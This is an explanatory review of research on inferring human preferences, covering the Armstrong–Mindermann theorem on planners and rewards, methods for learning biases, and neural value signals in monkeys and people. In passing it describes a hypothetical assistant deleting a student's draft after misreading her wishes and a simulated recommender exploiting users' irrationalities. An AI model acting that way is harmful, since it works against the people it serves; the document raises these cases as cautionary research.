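These results allow absurd planners. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, usually excludes absurd ones. For example, the hypothesis that the sun will stop rising next Tuesday fits every record of past sunrises, but it is less simple because it needs an extra clause. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether Occam's razor would also exclude the absurd decompositions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object.

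They construct three decompositions that fit any policy π but reveal nothing useful about what the person wants:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0. This is the creature of habit.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else. This person wants only to do what she does anyway.
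- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This person always does what she least wants to do.

All three descriptions are almost as simple as the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy is a billion bits long. To describe her as a creature of habit, we add an instruction to ignore the rewards and a reward function that always returns 0. The greedy description needs a loop that finds the highest reward, and a few lines that run the policy program and return 1 if an action matches its output. The anti-greedy description is the greedy one with two minus signs added. In each case, the additions might take a few hundred bits.

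No decomposition can be much shorter than a billion bits, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. If some pair took only half a billion bits, adding a short instruction to run it would give a program for the policy of about half a billion bits, but the shortest such program takes about a billion. The three degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest decompositions.

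Simplicity also can't separate a sensible decomposition from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose the woman in fact likes cake, likes being healthy even more, and underestimates how often she gives in to temptation. In the reversed account, she dislikes cake, dislikes being healthy even more, and systematically acts against her own preferences. The reversed account fits her behaviour equally well, and its description is longer by only two minus signs.

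The proofs depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the operations that build these alternative pairs never add more than c bits, and they treat complexities within c bits of each other as comparable. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the condition seems mild because ordinary languages can express a loop and a minus sign briefly.

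However, two accounts of comparable complexity need not be equally probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so if the minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed account is about a thousand times less probable. But a programmer can write a planner that minimises penalties as easily as one that maximises rewards, so either account could be the one that needs the extra bits.

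Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the creature of habit, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a pair that describes the woman as a creature of habit on weekdays and as greedy at weekends.

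The argument that Occam's razor is insufficient also relies on the claim that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim only as a conjecture.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the largest possible regret, if any reward function is possible | Proved |
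| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| A pair and its reversal have comparable complexity | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The sensible pair is far from the simplest | Conjecture |

### Is the sensible decomposition complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann count a decomposition as sensible if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They expect such a decomposition to be complicated, partly because it has to specify biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. For example, nothing matters to the creature of habit, so it never makes a mistake.

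They also argue that the decomposition depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais problems in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple method for decomposing behaviour sensibly.

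Some readers of the paper object that a sensible decomposition can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. Suppose people do have desires and pursue them with a biased planner. The shortest program for the woman's policy might then consist of her planner and her desires. A program for the creature of habit would need all of that plus an instruction to ignore the rewards, so it would be slightly longer. The theorems would still be true, but Occam's razor would lead to the right answer.

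The same critics worry that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. We could instead suppose that the universe began empty and that its only law lists everything that ever happens. Stating this degenerate theory takes little more than stating the list itself, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't help physicists find the laws of nature.

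Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physical theories. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. With preferences it does matter, because the cake-lover and cake-hater readings make identical predictions about the woman but imply that different lunches would be good for her. Physical laws also help us work out what would have happened in other circumstances, but a policy already specifies what she would do in every circumstance. We therefore need the decomposition only to judge what would be good for her.

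That explains why a wrong decomposition would be harmful, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor would choose one. The disagreement is over whether a short program could compute a person's biases from her policy. A sensible decomposition must contain enough information to generate both the policy and the biases. It could be nearly as short as the degenerate ones if the biases follow from the policy in some simple way, but it must be longer if they don't. The lack of a known method is weak evidence that they don't, since few people have searched with anything like a complete policy. The conjecture is therefore open, but the result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it.

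Some researchers already use Occam's razor to argue for something close to the creature of habit. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their social environment, and that behaving rationally is one of the norms they can learn. The paper argues that this is simpler than rational-choice theory, which needs both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. "Simpler" here means that the theory has fewer basic assumptions, not that it takes fewer bits to describe one person, so the argument doesn't prove the conjecture. But it suggests that the simplest account of behaviour might not contain a planner and a reward function.

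### How people read each other

People seem to do what the theorem rules out. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer each other's goals, even from actions that fail. If a man pulls on a door marked "push", onlookers can tell that he wants to go through it.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples. One is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter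 more than tastes. Most people would find the first too obvious to mention, so a programmer could easily build it into a system without noticing.

Shared assumptions can explain why people agree about what someone wants. But people who share a mistaken assumption will also agree, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. It also doesn't mean that a programmer could easily write the assumptions down. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skills, which feel simple to most people but are very hard to turn into an algorithm.

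A few normative assumptions can rule out many explanations of behaviour. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that someone who eats cake hates it and is perfectly irrational. It is harder to choose between explanations when all of them are plausible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several long nights. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

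### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Christiano described what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls the problem easy because it removes the practical difficulties of collecting data and running programs, but he thinks it is still wide open.

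A perfect model of a driver's behaviour is enough to imitate her, but it will also reproduce her mistakes, such as missing a turning on the way home. To drive better than she does, a system must distinguish mistakes like the missed turning from choices like her detour past the bakery. This requires a model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", not an afterthought.

Christiano points out that we can't use predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, to decide which parts of a person's behaviour to keep. He doubts that writing down how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than fully modelling their behaviour. Cognitive science might eventually answer the question, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

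Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-planning system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Christiano expects the same approach to fail for designing a city or running a company, where nobody has a simple account of what a mistake is.

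Irrationality can make preferences easier to infer if we know what form it takes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach the one she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn more from her path than from the rational person's.

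### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner if given some extra assumptions. They simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had non-zero rewards. Some planned optimally, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a version with softmax noise.

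In both methods, the planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned a policy. Both assumed that a person plans the same way on similar maps. One method also assumed that the observer knows the true rewards for some maps. It trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. The other assumed that people are close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

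To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages over all the simulated people:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a softmax planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
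| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The method in the last row illustrates the theorem. For people who planned optimally, it predicted actions on new maps better than any other method, with 72.4% accuracy against 63.6% for the version that started near optimal, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

Learning the planner therefore beat assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor planner. For optimal people, replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's poor planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for people whose choices had no noise. Adding softmax noise to an otherwise optimal person's choices reduced the exact algorithm's score to 8.7%, and its average over everyone was 71.9%. An exact algorithm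 that allowed for noise might have done better. The researchers also programmed all the biases, which were simple, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work on real people.

More recent work has improved the learning but still needs assumptions. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which the true rewards are known. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. With enough data, it is provably as good as any method can be, provided that the behaviour it is applied to comes from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on.

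Tasks with a known reward are hard to use for learning about most human preferences. A researcher can pay people to reach a target, treat the payment as the known reward, and learn how their behaviour relates to it. But the same people may make different mistakes when they choose a career. To check whether the learned relationship still holds, the researcher would need to know what they want from a career, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

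*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the narrower assumption that people sometimes overlook things they care about. If someone's first demonstrations seem to neglect a feature of the task, the program treats them as weak evidence about that feature and relies more on further demonstrations that target it. It models both sets with the same reward function but different levels of rationality. The first demonstrations alone would be just as consistent with the person not caring about the feature.

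*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears, her behaviour reveals her preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. Stronger guarantees about what the observer can infer are possible if she follows softmax choice. But as the paper acknowledges, perfect softmax choice requires her to know the value of every action exactly, so it poorly describes people with limited abilities.

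### Learning irrationalities before values

A system that learned how people make mistakes before learning what they want could do harm. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five to her irrationalities, such as its cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video and her irrationalities, then

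probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user = 10 − 100Δ_R².

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. She will finish it 52% of the time, and it is worth 5 to her. Another has Δ_R² = 0.13 and Δ_p² = 0.1. She will finish it 79% of the time, but it is worth −3, because she would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that optimises for finished videos will choose the second.

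In the simulation, users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender given both their preferences and their irrationalities, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video they would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3. A recommender given only the preferences did less harm at first, then more as it learned the irrationalities. One given only the irrationalities exploited them fully from the start and became less harmful as it learned the preferences.

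The numbers come from a toy model whose formulas guarantee some conflict between finishing a video and enjoying it. The harm also depends on the recommender's goal, since the system that served users well had the same information about them. Gorman and Armstrong worry about systems whose goals are still wrong or unfinished, because knowing human weaknesses gives such systems power. They recommend that these systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This is a reason not to train a planner first, as Shah and colleagues did with known rewards, unless the system can't act on what it has learned until it knows what people want.

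## Value signals in recordings of single neurons

Behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how she makes mistakes, so some researchers record brain activity. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a fine electrode can detect the spikes of a single neuron. Most of this work uses monkeys that choose between pairs of drinks. The experimenter infers from the choices how much each drink is worth to the animal, then looks for neurons whose firing rate (spikes per second) rises or falls with that inferred value.

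Similar recordings in people are rare because they require electrodes implanted for medical reasons. In 2011 Rick Jenison and colleagues found 16 neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, that responded in proportion to the values patients placed on foods they could buy.

### Juice choices and value cells

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, gave two monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the ratio of amounts at which a monkey would choose each juice half the time. In one session, a unit of juice A was worth 4.1 units of juice B.

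This exchange rate lets us express the value of every offer in units of B. One unit of A is worth 4.1 units of B, and two units of A are worth 8.2. A neuron that tracks the value of the chosen offer should therefore fire about as fast when the monkey chooses one unit of A as when it chooses four units of B.

The researchers recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. The firing of 505 of them (54%) varied with the offers. Some tracked the value of one of the juices, others the value of the chosen juice, and others which juice the monkey chose. Firing depended on where the options appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes in fewer than 5% of neurons, so the signals mostly concerned the juices rather than the movements needed to get them.

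A second study by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), found that neurons' value responses typically stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to valuing a steak equally whether the alternative is salmon or lobster, which would help keep choices transitive.

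But the juice whose value a neuron represents can change with the options. WashU Medicine reports that in later work from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, neurons that represented the value of grape juice in one set of choices represented the value of kiwi punch in the next. Anyone reading values from these cells has to work out again what each one represents whenever the options change.

### The slope of a utility curve

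An exchange rate between juices doesn't show whether a second unit of juice is worth as much as the first. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used certainty equivalents to draw utility curves for two monkeys. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml of juice for certain and a coin flip between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. Setting u(0.1) = 0 and u(1.2) = 1 gives u(0.76) = 0.5. Coin flips between 0.1 and 0.76 ml and between 0.76 and 1.2 ml gave the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and further gambles filled in the rest of the curve.

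Both curves were steepest in the middle. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The curves also accurately predicted the monkeys' certainty equivalents for 12 new gambles.

The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons in the midbrain while the monkeys received juice without making choices. These neurons are known for signalling reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Each of three cues announced a coin flip between two amounts 0.3 ml apart, so the larger amount was always 0.15 ml more than the monkey expected. If the neurons measured juice, all three pleasant surprises should have produced the same response. If they measured utility, the response should have been

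u(received) − u(expected) ≈ 0.15 × the slope of the utility curve.

The response was about twice as strong in the middle of the range, where the curve was steepest. Relative to baseline firing, the effect size was 1.4 for 0.8 ml, compared with 0.7 for 0.4 ml and 0.6 for 1.2 ml. Across the population, responses to disappointments were not significantly related to the slope, possibly because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow further.

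While recording from another 37 neurons, the researchers delivered juice at unpredictable moments. The monkeys expected almost nothing at any given instant, so the neurons' response was predicted to follow the utility curve itself. It followed the curve closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 for the two animals.

Stauffer and colleagues also fed the responses into a standard learning algorithm. For one monkey, the algorithm learned a higher value from the responses to 0.1 and 1.2 ml than from those to 0.5 and 0.8 ml, although both pairs average 0.65 ml. The monkey also preferred the riskier pair, so someone with only the recordings could have predicted that preference.

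The utility curves still depend on the assumption that monkeys weight an even chance at 0.5. Stauffer and colleagues used even chances in all the main gambles because they expected little distortion at that probability. If a monkey weights an even chance at 0.42, as the median participant in a prospect theory study did, the utility of 0.76 ml is 0.42 rather than 0.5.

### Bundles on the same indifference curve

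In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) tested for value signals by having monkeys choose between bundles of two drinks instead of gambles. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle with 0.3 ml each of blackcurrant and grape, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. Points like these made up the indifference curves.

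Of 694 orbitofrontal neurons, 441 responded during the task. A neuron counted as following the monkey's preferences only if its firing changed steadily from lower indifference curves to higher ones and didn't differ significantly between bundles on the same curve. One neuron fired most for the bundle on the highest curve, even though that bundle contained less blackcurrant than one alternative and less grape than another, so the amount of either juice alone can't explain its firing.

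Equal responses along an indifference curve are harder to establish because noisy firing can hide a small difference. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring each neuron to be sensitive enough to show a difference between curves. They also found neurons that responded to only one component of the bundle and followed the curves only as a population.

### Rebuilding utility and probability weighting

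The experiments described so far compare a neural response with an existing utility estimate. Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, went further and tried to reconstruct two monkeys' preferences from the activity of neurons recorded while the animals made no choices.

The monkeys, SUN and FU, first learned to read pie charts that showed an amount of liquid, from 0.1 to 1 ml, and the probability of getting it, from 10% to 100%. Ten amounts and ten probabilities made 100 lotteries. SUN made 44,883 choices between pairs of lotteries and FU made 19,292. With softmax choice, the best of four models for both monkeys gave a lottery the value

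V(p, m) = w(p) × u(m), where u(m) = m^α and w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

The exponent α was 0.80 for monkey SUN and 0.52 for monkey FU, so both utility curves flattened as amounts grew. Both monkeys gave a 50% chance a weight of about 0.7, whereas people usually give it less than 0.5.

In separate trials, a monkey looked at a single pie chart and waited for the outcome. The researchers recorded 686 neurons in two parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and two parts of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that is also involved in reward. They kept the 164 neurons whose firing either rose with both probability and amount or fell with both. To each one they fitted

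firing rate = g × w(p) × u(m) + b,

where b is the baseline and g is the size of the response, negative for neurons that fire less for better lotteries. Each neuron had its own α, δ and γ.

This formula described firing better than the three simpler models did in three of the four regions. In the fourth, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, no model was clearly best. The other three regions yielded 272 signals from 147 neurons, because a neuron could count more than once if it responded in several time windows.

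The signals varied a great deal, and a computer sorted them into five clusters by their fitted parameters. The largest cluster contained 48% of the signals and had an average α of 0.64. The second contained 29%, most of its neurons fired less for better lotteries, and its α was 0.29. A third contained 9% and had an α of 3.2, which means a utility curve that bends steeply upwards. No cluster matched either monkey's combination of utility and probability weighting.

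Imaizumi and colleagues combined the clusters in a small network:

1. For each lottery, calculate the response of each cluster, R₁ to R₅, from its average parameters.
2. Add the clusters that mostly respond more to better lotteries and subtract those that mostly respond less: R₁ − R₂ + R₃ − R₄ + R₅. Replace any negative total with zero.
3. Do this for the lottery on the left and the lottery on the right.
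4. Pick one of the two by softmax choice, with the totals as utilities and b = 1.

They ran every ordered pair of lotteries through the network four times, which gave 40,000 simulated choices. Then they fitted the simulated choices with the same model they had used for the monkeys:

| | SUN's choices | FU's choices | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (utility) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| δ (weighting) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
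| γ (weighting) | 1.43 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

The network has the right general shape, with a utility curve that flattens and a generous weight on middling probabilities. Nobody tuned its weights to the monkeys' choices, so this resemblance is real evidence. Working out certainty equivalents from the parameters shows how close it is in practice. These are the sure amounts, in millilitres, that match a chance of winning 1 ml:

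| Chance of 1 ml | SUN | FU | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The network values lotteries well when the chance of winning is high but badly when it is low, giving less than half the value that SUN's choices imply. It also pools 95 neurons from SUN with 52 from FU, so it doesn't model either monkey individually. The two differ considerably in their attitudes to risk, which a pooled network can't separate. Inferring one individual's utility function would require building a network from that individual's neurons and testing it against the same individual's choices.

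The reported uncertainty for α is small (0.017), but it covers only the randomness in the simulated choices. Recording a different sample of neurons could change the estimate by much more. The animals had also practised choosing between these charts for ten months, so their neurons' activity while they looked at a chart without choosing may still depend on that practice.

### Choosing without utility

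A correlation between firing and value suggests that the brain calculates a value for each option and compares the values. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) describe a rule that produces the same choices as this comparison without assigning a value to either option.

Suppose one gamble offers a 60% chance of 5 drops of juice and another offers a 40% chance of 8 drops. A chooser following the rule first compares the probabilities, which differ by 0.2, or 40% of their average, and then the amounts, which differ by 3 drops, or 46% of their average. Because the amounts differ more, the chooser ignores the probabilities and picks the gamble with more juice. That gamble also has the higher expected value, 3.2 drops against 3.

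This isn't a coincidence. Write the two probabilities as P + p and P − p, and the amounts as R + r and R − r. The first gamble has the higher expected value if

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r), which simplifies to p/P > −r/R.

Each side of the second inequality involves only one attribute. When each gamble is better on one attribute, the larger relative difference determines the choice. If the amounts are replaced with their utilities and the probabilities with decision weights, the resulting rule matches prospect theory in the same way.

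The rule can also produce misleading neural correlations. In a simulation, Piantadosi and Hayden calculated the difference between the options on whichever attribute the rule had picked. Across many trials, this difference had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value. Researchers could easily mistake a neuron that carried only the single-attribute difference for one that compares values.

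In a commentary on the paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied that the rule covers far fewer choices than its inventors claimed. Apple and orange flavours don't lie on a common scale, so there is no relative difference to calculate. He argues that an animal can compare them only by their subjective values. The rule also fails for lottery tickets that cost money. If a ticket pays R with probability P and costs C, its value is PR − C, which can't be split into separate comparisons of probability, prize and cost.

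The reply is persuasive for the 2006 experiment, where the juices differed in flavour. Piantadosi and Hayden suggested giving each flavour a number and multiplying it by the quantity, but a number for how good a flavour is already seems to be a value, if only of one attribute. The reply is less persuasive for gambles that vary only in amount and probability, like those Imaizumi and colleagues used.

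Imaizumi and colleagues recorded from neurons while monkeys saw one lottery at a time, with no second option to compare it with. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But a neuron could still track the amount on half the trials and the probability on the other half. Its average firing would rise with both, so it would pass the initial screening, but its average response would be a sum of its responses to the two attributes, whereas a lottery's value is a product. All four models that the study compared multiply the attributes, so the comparison could not have shown that a sum fit better.

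In 2021 Hayden and the neuroscientist Yael Niv made a broader case against value signals, arguing that the brain may not represent value on a common scale by default and that animals may learn policies directly. A neuron's activity can vary with value in a particular task even if the neuron's function is not to encode value.

Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals b times the difference in utility. A neuron that tracked how strongly a monkey was inclined to choose A would therefore correlate perfectly with the utility difference, even if the monkey had learned the inclination without calculating any utilities.

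Interfering with the brain gives a different kind of evidence. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off part of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex. The mice's exchange rates between juices then changed erratically, and their choices became more variable. According to Shi and colleagues (2022), electrical stimulation in monkeys has shown that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. By contrast, *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2015) reports that chance fluctuations in a single offer-value neuron have only a small correlation with the choice on that trial. The correlation also depends on how much of its noise the neuron shares with others, so a small correlation doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant.

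These results make it hard to dismiss the signals as by-products of choice. The results are weaker evidence against Hayden and Niv's view, because damage to the part of the brain that carries out a learned policy would also disrupt an animal's choices.

### Signals that rescale

Offer-value neurons adjust to the range of rewards available. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, their firing is a linear function of value in any given setting, but the slope is inversely proportional to the range.

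Suppose a neuron can add up to 20 spikes per second. In a session where offers range from 0 to 2 units of juice, it adds 10 spikes per unit. In a session where they range from 0 to 10 units, it adds only 2 per unit. An offer of 2 units therefore produces 20 extra spikes in the first session and 4 in the second. Someone who saw only the spikes would conclude that the juice had lost most of its value.

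This rescaling isn't a problem within one session, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary and the neuron's firing still correctly reflects that the step from 0 to 1 unit is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. But it can mislead when we compare goods with different ranges. If apple juice goes up to 2 units and grape juice up to 10, then 2 units of apple produce 20 extra spikes and 4 units of grape produce 8. A monkey that likes the two juices equally should take the grape, but a direct comparison of spikes would favour the apple.

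The same study reports that changing the range leaves the monkeys' preferences unchanged, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation before the choice is made. So a stable utility function can exist even though the firing of these neurons isn't one. To recover it, an observer has to undo the rescaling, which requires knowing the range the neurons have adapted to. That range is easy to determine in a laboratory with a fixed menu of juices, but nobody knows what it is for a person choosing between jobs.

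Value signals don't always rescale. The dopamine responses that Stauffer and colleagues recorded didn't adapt to the three gambles, perhaps because the experiment used a wide spread of rewards. When they measured utility again with amounts of only 0 to 0.5 ml, they got the lower part of the original curve rather than a shrunken copy of the whole. This is evidence that the monkeys' choices over that range reflected a stable utility function.

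Preferences can also change during a session. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys that gave up less and less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice as they drank. For 163 neurons, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues discarded the trials recorded after the monkeys had drunk enough to change their trade-offs. A utility function fitted to the remaining trials therefore describes the monkeys' preferences before they were sated.

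### Correcting choices with neural values

Researchers identify value signals by their match with choice, which makes it difficult to use the signals to find out when someone chooses badly. According to the laboratory page at Washington University in St. Louis, the researchers inferred the relative value of juices from choices and used it to interpret neuronal activity. The review *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* likewise estimates subjective value from choices and then compares it with dopamine responses.

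Suppose the monkey that treats a unit of juice A as worth 4.1 units of B has a neuron that adds 2 spikes for each unit of B the monkey chooses and 6 for each unit of A, an exchange rate of 3. The monkey may really value A at 3 units of B and choose it too often. Or the neuron may not measure value, or may measure it along with something else. The usual method favours the second explanation, because researchers identify value signals by their agreement with choice.

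Even the sign of the signal needs interpreting. Many of the neurons in the prospect theory study fired less for better lotteries, and the researchers subtracted their activity because they assumed that monkeys want more juice. Someone who assumed that the monkeys hated juice, and were as irrational as the cake-hater, could swap the additions and subtractions and fit the same recordings.

Neural data can be more useful when an animal's choices conflict. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, Shi and colleagues offered monkeys two juices either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately and were biased towards the second offer and towards the juice they generally preferred. The recordings linked the lower accuracy to weaker offer-value signals, the bias towards the second offer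 to the stage at which the monkeys compared the offers, and the bias towards the preferred juice to a later stage. By the neural measure of value, all three effects reduced the value the monkeys got from their choices.

We could have learned from behaviour alone that the two sets of choices disagreed, but not at which stage the disagreement arose. But we can call the later leanings mistakes only if we assume that the early signals represent what the monkey wants and that the later stages just carry it out. Someone who thinks preferences form during the comparison could interpret the same recordings as a change of mind.

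## Reading preferences from human brain scans and EEG

Researchers can rarely put electrodes inside a healthy person's brain, so most human studies record from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It times this activity to the millisecond but locates its source in the brain only roughly.

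Both methods pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons. In the monkey recordings, some neurons fired more for better lotteries and others fired less. If a region contains an even mixture of the two, a scan might show almost no change as value rises, even though the individual neurons carry plenty of information about value. The absence of a value signal in a human scan of a region is therefore weak evidence that the region has no such signal.

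### Predicting choices from foods people only looked at

Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain activity recorded when nobody is choosing can predict what people would choose. Their method has four steps:

1. People look at pictures of foods in an fMRI scanner without making any decisions about them.
2. They later make choices between foods.
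3. The researchers fit a model that relates the choices to the earlier brain responses.
4. They use the model to predict choices that played no part in fitting it, for new foods and for new groups of people.

The method is meant for use when choice data are missing or too limited for the usual methods. For instance, a government deciding whether to protect a wetland can't look up what people pay for it.

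A simple model of this kind is softmax choice with a weighted sum of brain responses in place of each option's utility. Suppose a scan measures how two brain regions respond to each food, and the fitted weights are 2 and −1. Crisps produce responses of 0.6 and 0.1, so their predicted utility is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. An apple produces 0.2 and 0.3, so its predicted utility is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.1. The difference is 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that the person will choose the crisps.

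The fourth step is essential because a real scan gives tens of thousands of numbers for each food. With so few foods, some combination of weights will fit almost any set of choices by accident. Only accurate predictions for foods or people outside the fitting data show that the model has captured a real link between brain activity and preference. Predicting for new people is harder in one respect, because it works only if different brains respond to liked foods in similar ways.

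Someone who guesses between two foods will be right half the time. Smith and colleagues judge their predictions accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying that scans could replace choices. Accuracy also has an upper limit below 100% when a person's choices vary. If someone picks crisps over an apple 73 times in 100, a model that always predicts crisps will be right 73% of the time on that pair.

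Measurement error lowers accuracy further. Suppose the true differences in value between pairs of foods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scanner adds error with a standard deviation of σ. If she always chooses the better food, the share of her choices that the scan predicts correctly is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²).

With σ = 2, the scan is right 65% of the time. Averaging four scans of each food halves the error and raises the accuracy to 75%, and averaging 16 scans raises it to 85%. But the person may get bored or hungry during the extra scans, which would change the values being measured.

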